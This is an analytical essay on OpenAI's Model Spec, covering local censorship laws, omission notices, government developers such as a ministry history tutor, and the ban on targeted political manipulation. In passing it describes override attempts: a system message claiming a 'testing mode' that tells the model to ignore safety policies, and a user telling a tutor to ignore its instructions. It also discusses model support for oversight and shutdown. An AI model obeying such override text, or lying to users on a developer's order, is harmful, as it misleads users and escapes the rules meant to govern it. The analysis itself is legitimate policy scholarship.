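The model is in a poor position to decide which law applies, because that can depend on the developer's and user's locations, which it often doesn't have. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation or what will happen to its answer later. When a developer uses the API, the model can't even determine whether there is a separate end user.

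When a law is vague, OpenAI's interpretation determines what the model can tell residents, unless a court settles the question. A ban on insulting the head of state, for example, might cover only obscene abuse, or it might also cover a harsh analysis of the president's budget. Residents may not be able to read OpenAI's interpretation. OpenAI says that the public Spec may not include every detail and that developers may not know a system message exists. But it promises to be transparent with users of its consumer products when it adapts the model significantly to local law.

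The answer also affects OpenAI's own interests. One of its three goals is to maintain its "license to operate", which the 2025 texts explain as protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. The phrase seems to cover whatever allows OpenAI to stay in business, including legal permission and public tolerance, rather than a particular permit. Where a government could fine the company or block ChatGPT, this goal gives OpenAI a reason to read a vague ban broadly. But protecting its reputation elsewhere is a reason to read the ban narrowly, because customers in other countries may object if they learn that ChatGPT hides criticism of a president.

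The goal of protecting OpenAI's license to operate also covers government pressure that has no basis in enacted law. Suppose a minister threatens to block ChatGPT unless it stops discussing a corruption case, but no statute forbids the discussion. The threat creates no legal constraint, so the model has no reason under the law rule to change its answers. But the threat does endanger OpenAI's license to operate, which gives OpenAI a commercial reason to change the model's instructions.

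Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* made a similar point about the first draft, where the corresponding objective was to "reflect well on OpenAI". He appreciated the company's candour about its motives but pointed out that the objectives had no set order. He would have made reflecting well on OpenAI an explicit veto, so that the model would help people as long as its help was not harmful to humanity on balance and did not reflect poorly on OpenAI.

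In the 2025 texts, OpenAI left the three goals unranked and used the chain of command to settle conflicts between them, so this goal did not override the other two. That was probably better for users under an aggressive government. If the goal had overridden the others, the minister's threat could have become a reason for the model to refuse to answer. Under the published texts, the model needs an applicable instruction to refuse, and OpenAI has to decide whether to give it one.

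### Who controls the top level

In his review of the February 2025 version, thezvi listed several long-term worries about the chain of command. One was that anyone with access to platform-level rules, possibly including an AI, could take full control of the model and direct it toward any objective. He suggested that OpenAI's structure might be closer to RoboCop than to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In the film, a company builds a police cyborg with a secret directive that prevents him from arresting its executives.

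OpenAI's later changes partly address this worry. In an example from the October 2025 Spec, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies, and the user then asks for a sexual story about a high-school pupil. OpenAI wants the model to refuse, because a system message can't override a root-level rule. OpenAI also dropped a provision that let a system message switch the model to another version of the Spec. With these changes, a hacker or rogue employee who can write only system messages should no longer be able to override the root-level rules.

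This guarantee applies to models OpenAI deploys publicly. OpenAI notes that models without such restrictions can be very useful for safety testing. Anyone who can rewrite the Spec and retrain the model still controls the root level.

The October 2026 version adds a section that, as thezvi describes it, says the model must actively support human oversight, correction and shutdown. The model should also flag disagreements and any evidence that someone has compromised its oversight. He was happy to see the section, and it is a reasonable precaution against a model with bad goals. But if a government gained control of OpenAI's decisions, it would also acquire a model that OpenAI had trained to accept correction. Flagging compromised oversight would then be of limited use if the government controlled the people who received the warning.

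OpenAI defended the chain of command in its March 2026 post, though not in reply to this objection. It wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result in a particular case. It argues that if it instead trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, the company would be "in the position of adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers the chain of command because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

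This is a good argument against having the model serve OpenAI's idea of the social good. Suppose one user wants a speech in favour of a wealth tax and another wants a speech against it. Such a model might help only one of them, and the same bias would recur across an enormous number of conversations. A model that follows instructions within fixed limits would help both.

But the argument doesn't cover state pressure on OpenAI. It explains why the model shouldn't judge its instructions, but assumes that the top-level instructions express OpenAI's own decisions. If a government forces OpenAI to write a rule, that rule has the same rank as one OpenAI chose freely, and the model has no procedure for treating the two differently. Who makes the moral judgements matters more when the model is trained not to make them itself.

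Some of OpenAI's other commitments are more relevant to state pressure. In the same post, OpenAI restates its pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That would rule out a message making ChatGPT flatter a ruling party as a favour to a minister. It is less clear that the pledge would still apply if a statute required such a message, because OpenAI exempts legal compliance from a related promise about adapting its products to particular countries.

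OpenAI also argues that publishing the rules constrains changes to them, because any change has to be explicit. If OpenAI keeps to this, the public could read any new root-level rule added at a government's request. The constraint is weaker for system messages and internal policies. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec doesn't describe every internal policy distinction, so a government could influence the model's answers without any change to the published text.

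Governments can also influence OpenAI without a law. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the United States government its plans and the models' capabilities before launching the GPT-5.6 family on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI began with a preview for a small group of trusted partners and told the government who was taking part. By 9 July, it was starting to roll out GPT-5.6 Sol, the family's flagship, in ChatGPT.

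The delay was short, and the request concerned access to the models, not their answers. This is one case, and it provides no evidence that a government has altered an answer. Still, OpenAI complied with what it describes as a request, not a legal requirement. The chain of command couldn't have affected the outcome, because it ranks instructions to a model and the company made this decision.

There is a case for leaving it to OpenAI, rather than the model, to resist government orders. OpenAI can challenge an order in court, publicise it or withdraw from a country. A model can't do any of these things, and if it tried to judge which orders were legitimate, it might defy a proper court order as readily as an abusive one. But a user in a country with an abusive government then depends on OpenAI's willingness to accept a fine or lose a market, which no ranking of instructions can guarantee.

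## Local laws that require answers to be cut or changed

OpenAI can obey a country's censorship law instead of defying the government or leaving. Under the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's models may then remove or change part of an answer to comply with the law, but they must tell the user each time.

### The procedure in the October 2025 text

The instructions are part of the rule on applicable law. OpenAI gives them in this order:

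1. The model operates within the applicable law, including local law where OpenAI has adapted a product to one country, as far as the red-line principles allow.
2. Where those principles require it, the model still provides safety-critical information, adds context or refuses a request.
3. If local law requires a change to an answer, the model preserves the user's agency and avoids undermining the user's ability to form an informed opinion.
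4. If the model leaves something out, it states in the same response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information.
5. If the model adds something, it identifies the addition.

The model has to tell users about an omission only when the law requires it to leave out something the Spec would otherwise allow. It doesn't need to mention a ban on publishing bomb-making instructions, because it would withhold them anyway. But if a country bans the publication of opinion polls in the week before an election, the model has no other reason to withhold them and must explain the omission.

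The notice has to appear in every response that leaves something out. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and few people would read it. A notice inside the answer is also more likely to reach other readers if the user copies the answer into an email or school essay.

OpenAI asks less of the model when the law requires an addition. Suppose every answer about a disputed island must include the sentence "The island has always belonged to our country." The model must identify the sentence as an addition, but OpenAI doesn't explicitly require it to give the reason. OpenAI also doesn't explain what the model should do if the sentence is false. The model may add context, for example that a neighbouring state also claims the island, but OpenAI mentions this only as a way to uphold the red-line principles.

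These instructions also assume that the model itself cuts the text. In its March 2026 post, OpenAI notes that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. If a separate filter deleted a paragraph after the model wrote it, the model would have no record of the deletion and couldn't report it. OpenAI would have to make the filter add the notice.

### Safety-critical information

OpenAI doesn't define "safety-critical information" in the law rule or the red-line principles, but some cases are clear. If a government banned all information about an illegal drug, including what to do after an overdose, the model should still explain how to recognise an overdose and get emergency help, because someone could die without that advice. A history of the drug's use in nightclubs isn't safety-critical, so the model should leave it out and tell the user it has done so.

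Other cases are harder to divide. In a country that bans reports of unrest, a user might ask whether it is safe to walk to the central station while soldiers are shooting at demonstrators there. If the model has reliable information about the shooting, it should warn her to stay away. It is less clear whether the model should also tell her who is shooting. She might need to know this to avoid soldiers on another street, but it is also the fact the government most wants to hide.

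The exception seems to cover what a person needs to stay safe, and the ban still covers the rest of the story. OpenAI would have to decide how much detail safety requires, and a government could press it to include very little.

### What localization may override

For ChatGPT and its other direct-to-consumer products, OpenAI also promises that customisation, personalisation and localisation will never override any principle above guideline level. Guidelines cover things like tone, so a local version could be more formal or use local idioms. But it couldn't favour one side of a political dispute to suit local taste, because the objectivity principle is at user level, which ranks above guideline level.

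The promise covers localization "except as it relates to legal compliance", so a law can make a local version of ChatGPT less objective without OpenAI breaking the promise. The rule on complying with the law is still at system level, however, so it can override objectivity but not the root-level rule on privacy.

"As it relates to" is also looser than "as the law requires". If OpenAI read a vague ban broadly and removed lawful criticism as well, it could argue that the removal relates to legal compliance. The disclosure duty covers content omitted "due to legal requirements", so OpenAI could also take the view that no law had required the cut and not notify users.

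The product matters as much as the wording:

| Promise | ChatGPT and other consumer products | API applications and organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on severe harms, human control and privacy | OpenAI commits to it | OpenAI commits to it |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | OpenAI commits to it | OpenAI encourages customers to follow it |
| Transparency about significant changes due to local law | OpenAI commits to it | OpenAI encourages customers to follow it |
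| No localization that overrides principles above guideline level, except for legal compliance | OpenAI commits to it | OpenAI encourages customers to follow it |

OpenAI says that these further promises may not make sense for every customer. For example, a program that reads the model's output might accept only a number, and a sentence about censorship would break it. OpenAI adds that users can "always" get a transparent experience from its consumer products, but this is true only where people can use those products. If a government blocks ChatGPT and allows only an edition run by a ministry, people living there don't have that option.

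OpenAI's localization policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), contains a stronger version of the promise. Localization can affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented", and the policy omits the earlier exception for legal compliance. Yet in the next item, OpenAI promises to disclose content that ChatGPT omits for legal reasons. Omitting all criticism of a president, for example, would clearly change the balance of facts. The two promises are consistent only if the ban on changing facts applies to changes OpenAI chooses to make, and not to those a law requires.

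The policy also makes the scope of the disclosure duty less certain. In the Spec, the duty is an instruction to the model that developers can't override, with no exception for the API. But OpenAI lists the notice in each response among the policy's promises for consumer products. The Spec is better evidence of how the model should behave, but an API customer who reads the policy might reasonably expect to be able to omit the notices.

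### A ban on criticising the head of state

The following example shows how much of an answer can remain when a local law requires cuts or changes. A country bans all criticism of its head of state, and OpenAI has adapted ChatGPT to comply. After a severe drought, a resident asks how well the president handled it. His supporters credit him with importing water quickly. State auditors found that he had delayed repairs to the main reservoir for two years, and farmers blame him for their losses.

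Without the ban, the model would report both sides and the evidence for each. With it, the answer should still contain what the law allows, such as how little rain fell, when rationing began and how much water the government imported. It would then need a notice along these lines:

> This answer leaves out criticism of the president's handling of the drought because the law in this country forbids publishing it. It is therefore not a complete assessment.

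The first sentence gives the type of information and the reason. OpenAI doesn't explicitly require the second sentence, but it helps the resident avoid forming an opinion on incomplete evidence. For the same reason, the model shouldn't conclude that the president handled the drought well. It can report that view if it attributes it to his supporters.

The model's notice that something is missing can also be more or less specific. "Some content is unavailable" gives neither the type of content nor the reason for the omission, while "The auditors found a two-year delay" reveals the missing content. "Critical findings by state auditors" falls between the two and would be the most useful to a resident who wants to look for the findings elsewhere. But that wording might also count as criticism under a broadly worded law, so OpenAI would probably choose the vaguer notice.

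If tests show that the reservoir water is unsafe, the model should tell the resident not to drink it, even if the president has declared it clean. The model doesn't need to add that the president lied. The warning may break the law because it contradicts him, but the exception for safety-critical information covers it.

The ban might also conflict with the red-line principle on human control, under which OpenAI won't allow its models to be used for "eroding participation in civic processes". If the president is up for re-election next month, residents will vote without access to the main evidence against him. But almost any ban on political criticism has a similar effect to some degree, and if all such bans crossed the red line, OpenAI would have little need for a procedure for disclosing political omissions. OpenAI presumably means something narrower, though it doesn't explain where the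 limit is.

### A law against the notice

The legislature now makes it an offence to reveal that a text omits criticism of the president. When the resident repeats her question, the general duty to operate within legal constraints counts against telling her about the omission, but the disclosure duty requires it. Both duties are in the same rule and have the same rank, so the chain of command doesn't settle the conflict.

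The Model Spec's wording supports giving the notice even where a law forbids it. The disclosure duty is more specific than the duty to comply with the law, since it applies only once a law has forced an omission. It covers "any content omitted" for legal reasons and has no exception for laws that forbid notices. OpenAI also makes legal compliance subject to the red-line principles. For ChatGPT, these commit OpenAI to transparency when local law significantly changes the model's behaviour, especially where this could affect fundamental human rights. Removing all criticism of a head of state is a significant change, and it affects freedom of expression.

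The best argument against the notice is the legal-compliance exception. The disclosure duty is above guideline level, so OpenAI could drop it from a local version to comply with the law without breaking its promise about localization. But OpenAI's commitment to transparency is a separate promise with no such exception.

OpenAI doesn't directly address a law that forbids notices, but the model could decline to answer the question at all. The resident would then know that she hasn't had an answer, whereas an edited answer with no notice looks complete. OpenAI lists refusal among the ways to uphold the red-line principles. It also tells the model, in a root-level section on following instructions, to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction, although that sentence may concern only tasks beyond the model's abilities. A refusal that gives no reason would still not meet the disclosure duty.

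OpenAI could also turn the notice off with a system message, which the model should obey. Doing this in ChatGPT would break OpenAI's public commitment to transparency, and residents couldn't tell from the answers that it had happened. The law rule doesn't commit OpenAI to challenging such a law in court or withdrawing from the country.

### The argument from universal access

OpenAI follows local law because it wants to serve all of humanity. A student can still get help with algebra if ChatGPT omits criticism of the president, but not if the government blocks ChatGPT. In its localization policy, OpenAI compares AI to electricity in importance and notes that only a few countries can develop frontier models themselves. On this view, people in other countries would lose a lot if a company refused to censor.

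But even when censorship is disclosed, it keeps information from users. The resident who reads the notice about the drought still doesn't learn what the auditors found, and she can't form an informed opinion of the president without it. OpenAI's compliance also lets the government keep its ban without losing access to the best models. If no leading AI company would remove the criticism, the government would have to choose between the two.

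The strongest reply is that residents may never be offered an uncensored ChatGPT. If the government can and will block it, residents might instead use a domestic model that removes the same criticism without telling them. A person who finds no criticism of the president may then conclude that there isn't any. A notice that ChatGPT's answer has been cut prevents this mistake and gives her a reason to ask a relative abroad or look for a foreign newspaper.

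This is a good reply if the government would really block ChatGPT and residents can find the missing information elsewhere. If the government is bluffing, OpenAI omits the criticism unnecessarily. If residents have no other sources, they learn from the notice that something is missing but have no way to get it.

The reply also depends entirely on the notice, because without it an edited answer from ChatGPT would be as misleading as one from the domestic model. Yet a government could threaten to block ChatGPT over the notice, just as it did over the criticism, and universal access would then be a reason to give up the notice too. The argument from access sets no limit on what OpenAI should give up. To set one, OpenAI needs the red-line principles or some other commitment that it will keep even if a country blocks ChatGPT.

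### Country versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI works with governments on local versions through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and set a goal of ten projects with individual countries or regions for the first phase. On 12 September 2025, OpenAI added a link to the programme's guiding principles and released the version of the Spec that probably introduced the wording on local deployments. The shared date makes it more likely that OpenAI wrote that wording with these projects in mind.

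In February 2026, the only country version OpenAI named was a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. The company was adapting it to local curricula and teaching methods and exploring pilots with other countries. Nothing in its description of the Estonian version involves legal censorship. But the pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, which OpenAI offers to educational institutions, so it may count as an organisation's subscription. OpenAI only encourages customers with such subscriptions to follow the further promises.

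A reported version for the United Arab Emirates is closer to the worked example. Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* describes negotiations with an AI conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The planned model would be fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project told Semafor that the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

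A government's wish for a sympathetic chatbot isn't a legal constraint, so the law rule doesn't cover it. OpenAI's promise about localization would rule out a political slant adopted for that reason in a consumer product, but OpenAI might only encourage objectivity in a product that G42 or a ministry ran for its own users. The disclosure duty wouldn't apply to a slant adopted to please a customer, because it covers only changes that a law requires.

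Semafor also reported that OpenAI would continue to offer the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE, and would adapt it where Emirati law prohibits certain content. This fits the procedure in the Spec much better. If OpenAI follows the Spec, users of that version should see a notice whenever ChatGPT leaves something out of an answer to comply with the law.

The evidence for a special Emirati version of ChatGPT is still weak. Semafor described unfinished talks, and the claim about the political line came from one unnamed person. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince of Abu Dhabi on 2 November 2026, and a series of agreements followed. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) concerns public services and schooling, neither of which implies a separate version, so the agreements don't confirm that one exists.

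OpenAI has more at stake in the UAE than access for its residents. According to Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026), the company was seeking a huge new funding round with help from Middle Eastern investors. A company in that position has a financial reason to accommodate a government's wishes, including those that no law requires it to meet.

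### The disclosure duty in the October 2026 version

The commitment to transparency about local law probably remained in force after the rewrite of 29 October 2026, along with access to safety-critical information and the legal-compliance exception. The evidence is indirect and rests on thezvi's finding that the red-line principles were unchanged.

His finding doesn't settle whether the model must still put a notice in each response, because that requirement was in the law rule, not the red-line principles. Neither Infobae's summary of the changelog nor OpenAI's August release note mentions a change to it. Dropping the notices would have been odd in the new text, which has honesty and transparency as one of its five values. It would also have contradicted the localization policy of February 2026, in which OpenAI promised a notice in each response for consumer products.

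### Law as a ceiling

Law is a ceiling on what the model can say only if no principle of the Spec can override a legal requirement. The October 2025 text comes close to this for political speech. In the drought example, the model omits the auditors' findings because the law requires it, even though the model has no other reason to withhold them and the principle of objectivity calls for including them.

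The model should warn about the reservoir even if a law forbids ChatGPT to contradict the president about the water, so the claim is false. It is probably also false for the October 2026 version, if the law rule still refers to the unchanged red-line principles.

That exception is weaker on the API, but even there, root-level rules such as the one on privacy outrank the law rule.

A law against notices would be another counterexample if OpenAI kept the notice, as OpenAI's wording suggests it should. This counterexample is less certain than the exception for safety-critical information because OpenAI has not addressed such a law.

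Neither exception lets residents see the criticism itself. Under the October 2025 text, a government can have almost any criticism removed from ChatGPT's answers unless someone's safety depends on it. Hiding the removal as well would require OpenAI to break a public commitment.

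## User freedom when a government is the developer

A government can change what people learn from a model without passing a law. If a ministry builds a service on OpenAI's API, it writes the service's instructions, which outrank users' requests. OpenAI's promises of user freedom limit the ministry less than they seem to, partly because OpenAI also protects developers' freedom to customise the model.

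### Discussing, customising and being steered

In the first draft, OpenAI (2024) treated freedom mostly as control over a tool. One of the draft's broad objectives was to "assist the developer and end user", and OpenAI designed the rules and defaults to give both as much control as possible within clear limits.

In February 2025, OpenAI added intellectual freedom to the Model Spec, the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions" on even the most controversial subjects. OpenAI wrote that no idea was inherently off limits for discussion, as long as the model didn't cause significant harm. The post *OpenAI* (2025) on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, called the Spec "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral" and cited its bans on hateful content and on praise for violent extremism.

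Human agency is one of the five values in the October 2026 version. Infobae describes new principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals.

These phrases cover at least three freedoms. Suppose a woman reads the news through an app that runs on an OpenAI model. She is free to discuss ideas if the app answers her questions about a political scandal. She is free to customise the model if she can ask for a summary in the voice of a conservative columnist. She is free from steering if the model doesn't try to influence her vote. But the app's developer can customise the model too, and its instructions outrank hers, so it can keep the scandal out of her answers or slant every summary.

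### Censorship repeated at scale

The October 2025 text of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warns against censorship that, at scale, could "shut out some viewpoints from public life". OpenAI calls the freedom to have, hear and discuss ideas a foundation of a self-governing society.

A single refusal does little harm, because the user can look elsewhere. But a model talks to so many people that if it changes the subject whenever anyone asks about a banned trade union, a whole country may hear less about the union. Under the warning, the model should therefore consider the effect of giving the same response to everyone who asks, as well as the effect of a single answer. A recipe app can still decline to discuss sport, because no viewpoint would disappear even if every recipe app did the same.

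The warning is in "Assume best intentions", a root-level section, so it seems to outrank any developer, but how much authority it has is unclear. OpenAI presents intellectual freedom there as a consequence of the model's bias towards assuming good intentions, and says such biases are "defaults only" and must never override instructions from higher in the chain of command. Nothing ranks above root level, so this makes sense only if the biases have less authority than the section's label suggests. However, the warning isn't one of the listed biases, so OpenAI may have meant it to have full root-level authority.

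### The levels from version to version

The other passages on freedom mostly have low ranks:

| Passage | October 2025 | Other versions |
|---|---|---|
| Warning against censorship at scale | Root | "Assume best intentions" was an overridable default in 2024 |
| "Don't have an agenda" | No level shown | A related default in 2024: "Don't try to change anyone's mind" |
| Objectivity | User | Overridable default in 2024; user level in February 2025 and March 2026 |
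| Arguing for any viewpoint on request | User | User level in February 2025 |
| "No topic is off limits" | Guideline | Guideline level in February 2025 |

The 2024 entries come from the list of defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the February 2025 levels from thezvi, and the March 2026 level from OpenAI. The level of the censorship warning in February 2025 is uncertain. In its announcement, OpenAI placed intellectual freedom under two other parts of the Spec, "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together".

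For October 2026, thezvi reports that users can still explicitly override user-level principles, and mentions no change in rank for any of these passages. Infobae reports that users and developers may still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, so objectivity is probably still a user-level principle.

"Don't have an agenda" bars the model from steering users by psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, leaving out certain viewpoints or refusing to engage with controversial topics, but only when the model pursues "an agenda of its own". A model that conceals a fact because a ministry told it to is pursuing the ministry's agenda, so the section doesn't prohibit it. The section's missing authority level matters little, because the root-level section "No other objectives" already bars the model from having goals of its own.

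OpenAI has also changed its view of what counts as steering. According to *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a DeepLearning.AI article on the first draft, the model could tell a user who insisted that the Earth is flat that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. In October 2025, OpenAI marked a very similar reply as a violation when a user says taxes are bad and asks the model to change his mind. By then the model was supposed to supply arguments on request and leave the conclusion to the user.

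### A history tutor for a ministry

Suppose 140 people died in 1986 when soldiers broke up a strike at a cement works. The government says the soldiers returned fire on armed rebels. Survivors say the soldiers shot strikers who had surrendered, and a later exhumation found bullet wounds in the backs of most of the dead. The education ministry builds a history tutor on OpenAI's API that every secondary school uses, and a student asks it, "Did the soldiers shoot people who had surrendered?"

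If the ministry has only told the model to act as a history tutor, the model should give the student both accounts and the evidence from the exhumation. It shouldn't guess that the ministry would prefer the official account, because only an explicit instruction can override the objectivity rule. thezvi quotes an example from the October 2026 version in which a user who once called himself a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should still give him the views of both supporters and critics.

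The ministry then adds an instruction to teach the official account. The Model Spec allows this because developer instructions outrank its objectivity principle. In OpenAI's closest example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the model should say no and argue the case. OpenAI marks a balanced reply as a violation, even though the user may not know that the developer chose the model's position.

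But unlike affirmative action, who shot whom is a matter of fact, not opinion. The ministry hasn't told the tutor to lie, and the rule against lying still applies. That rule also covers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The tutor can teach the government's account at length, but when the student asks directly, it should attribute that account to the government and mention the evidence against it.

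A government could give a stricter instruction, such as "Do not discuss other accounts." This would override "No topic is off limits", which has the lowest level of authority. OpenAI illustrates that section with a question about Tiananmen Square. The model should describe the 1989 massacre and the Chinese censorship of it, and replying "that's beyond my current scope" is a violation. A recipe app's assistant should give almost the same reply to a question about sport. The reply is acceptable only if the developer, rather than the model, has narrowed the scope. A student can't undo the developer's restriction. In another OpenAI example, a pupil tells a maths tutor to ignore its instructions and solve a problem for him, and the tutor should keep giving hints.

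The tutor still shouldn't present the official account as the whole story. In the root-level section on privileged information, OpenAI forbids the model to apply a developer's instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user. If a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles, the model should mention that it can't answer in miles. By analogy, the student should get something like this:

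> I can't go into other accounts of the shootings here. The government's account is that the soldiers returned fire on armed rebels.

This protection doesn't apply if the ministry explicitly marks its instructions as confidential. The tutor may then omit the acknowledgement, though it should still refuse rather than lie. OpenAI ranks the outcomes from best to worst: a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and the disclosure of confidential information. Saying "Sorry, I can't help with that" would keep the instructions secret without deceiving the student. But if the tutor answers questions about every other strike that year, the refusal may make her curious.

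### An instruction to lie

To avoid this, the ministry could tell the tutor to say that no evidence contradicts the official account. The rule against lying is only at user level, so a developer can explicitly override it. OpenAI gives the example of a company that wants to hide that its bot, Fred, runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, the bot should answer, "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." OpenAI says the model should comply with developers "without trying to police the truth", although misleading people with its answers may violate the usage policies. If only the rank of the instructions mattered, the tutor should tell the student something false about the deaths of 140 people.

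The warning about censorship at scale is the best reason for the model to refuse. This tutor is in every school, so any censorship would be at scale. The limits in "Stay in bounds" override the warning, but a developer's instruction isn't one of those limits. The model should also disregard an instruction that defeats the intent of a higher-ranking one. Fred's lie, by contrast, protects a trade secret and hardly affects public debate.

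The description of the biases as "defaults only" supports compliance, as do OpenAI's examples, in which the model follows developers' instructions on both viewpoint and honesty. Refusal is probably the better reading, because otherwise the warning would not restrain the developer most able to remove a viewpoint from public life. But this argument may rule out too much. An instruction not to discuss other accounts also removes a viewpoint from every classroom, and OpenAI's general latitude for developers seems to allow it. The October 2025 text doesn't settle how far the warning restricts a developer.

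Other root-level rules would limit the tutor more clearly. If the strikers belonged to an ethnic minority, the ministry couldn't have the tutor demean or dehumanise them. Nor could it use the tutor to obtain the survivors' private phone numbers. The ban on targeted political manipulation could also apply if the ministry tailored propaganda to a particular group of pupils. The ministry could probably still stop the tutor from condemning the killings. OpenAI wants the model to state clearly that fundamental human rights violations such as genocide are wrong, but this is part of the user-level objectivity rule.

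Many of the students will be under 18. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) presents the company's principles for users aged 13 to 17 as guidance for ChatGPT. It is unclear how far they would protect a student who uses a ministry's own product.

Appealing to human agency doesn't clearly help the student either. A student who hears only one account is less able to form her own view of her country's history. But the passage on agency that thezvi quotes from the October 2026 version is mainly a warning to the model not to substitute its own judgement for what people want, and OpenAI applies the same approach to developers' instructions. The officials who wrote the tutor's instructions are people too, so the model would have to override what they want in order to give the student more choice.

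### The open-market assumption

OpenAI gives an economic reason for letting developers restrict users. In the February and October versions of its *Model Spec* (2025), it trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market".

This is plausible for most businesses. If a travel app hides a rival airline's flights, some travellers will notice that they can fly more cheaply and switch to another app. The first app loses money and has a reason to show more flights. This works only if users notice the restriction and have an alternative, and the developer cares about losing them.

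None of this holds reliably for the ministry. Pupils use the tutor because their school requires it, and taxes fund the ministry whether or not pupils like the tutor. Pupils may also not notice the restriction. A traveller can find a hidden flight by comparing prices, but a pupil who has never heard of the exhumation has no reason to look for it.

The ministry may still face some competition outside school. A student can ask ChatGPT the same question on her phone, though she may have to repeat the official account in the exam. If the government also blocks ChatGPT, that competition disappears. Elections could replace market pressure, since angry parents can vote a government out. But a government that can hide a massacre from schoolchildren is less likely to face free elections or an independent press, so the assumption is least likely to hold where users most need protection.

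Competition among AI companies could even make things worse. If OpenAI doesn't let the tutor deny the evidence, the ministry can go to another supplier or run a model whose weights anyone can download. The supplier most willing to accept the ministry's restrictions has the best chance of winning the contract.

OpenAI has some reasonable grounds for not vetting every ministry's history lessons. Doing so would let an American company decide disputed questions about other countries' pasts, and sometimes the official account is right. A narrower limit would avoid much of this problem by letting developers choose what a tutor teaches but not make it deceive a student who asks. McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* says the February 2025 update barred developers from feigning neutrality while pushing an agenda. In October 2025, however, OpenAI treated such deception mainly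 as a matter for its usage policies. It may act against the developer's account, but only if it discovers the deception and is willing to cut off a government.

### OpenAI's promise about its own products

In March 2026, OpenAI described a firmer pledge never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products. It attributed the pledge to the red-line principles, whose promise about customising consumer products already covered objectivity in the October 2025 text.

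The February 2025 version has no red-line principles, so the commitment first appeared between then and 27 October 2025, most likely in the September update. The explicit wording about system messages may not have appeared until the March 2026 post.

The pledge restricts the messages OpenAI sends in its own products, so it doesn't bind the ministry, which writes developer messages for a product of its own. OpenAI only encourages API customers to follow the same principles.

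The ministry would face a stricter standard if it published the tutor as a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that an outsider has adapted. In a comment on the objectivity rule, OpenAI writes that in consumer ChatGPT, an outsider's customisation must not make the model slant its answers or omit information in ways that leave users less able to judge for themselves. In ChatGPT, the tutor should therefore mention the exhumation even if the ministry tells it not to. The ministry could avoid this standard by using the API instead.

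## The ban on targeted political manipulation

If the education ministry asked for propaganda tailored to one group of pupils, the model should refuse, whether the ministry had built the tutor as a custom GPT or on the API. The Model Spec's rule against targeted political manipulation is at root level, so neither the ministry's instructions nor a system message from OpenAI can override it.

### From a default to a root-level rule

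The first draft had no such rule. None of the six rules listed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* is about political persuasion. The draft's closest provision was the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", which mainly concerned the model's own influence on the user.

Suppose a campaign manager had asked in 2024 for a letter that exploits one voter's fear of losing her job. The default wouldn't clearly have applied, because the letter was meant to change the mind of someone outside the conversation, and the manager could have overridden the default anyway. If the letter broke no law, the draft's rule on applicable law wouldn't have given the model a reason to refuse either.

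By February 2025, OpenAI had added a rule headed "Don't facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views". thezvi lists it among the platform-level rules of that version, so developers and users couldn't override it. In the October 2025 version, the rule has the same heading but is at root level, so system messages can't override it either.

The rule was probably still at root level in the version of 29 October 2026. thezvi reports only one change of rank, for the principle on side effects, and Infobae's summary of the changelog doesn't mention the manipulation rule. Removing the rule would also have been odd, because human agency was one of the document's five values. The rule's exact wording is less certain, because thezvi also found many small edits throughout the document.

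### Target and design

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI bans advice, instructions and content "specifically designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups". To fall under the ban, material must both target a specific person or group and be designed to manipulate them. Content for a broad or unspecified audience is acceptable unless it exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

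OpenAI illustrates the rule with these requests, among others:

| Request | Target | Means of persuasion | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech on why Candidate X is the best choice | Nobody in particular | The candidate's accomplishments | Write it |
| A letter to turn a neighbour, John, against the mayor | One man | His insecurities | Refuse, and offer a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him |
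| Posts to stir anti-government feeling among people aged 18 to 25 in Great Britain | An age group | Their economic anxieties | Refuse, and offer posts on personal finance and the economy for a broad audience |
| A father's request to have his own view of Candidate X changed | The user himself | Whatever would work on him | Give relevant information and general arguments, without tailored persuasion |
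| A letter to convince 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans | A group defined by age, race and sex | None specified | Refuse |
| Advice on turning Indian voters against their government | A national electorate | None specified | Refuse |

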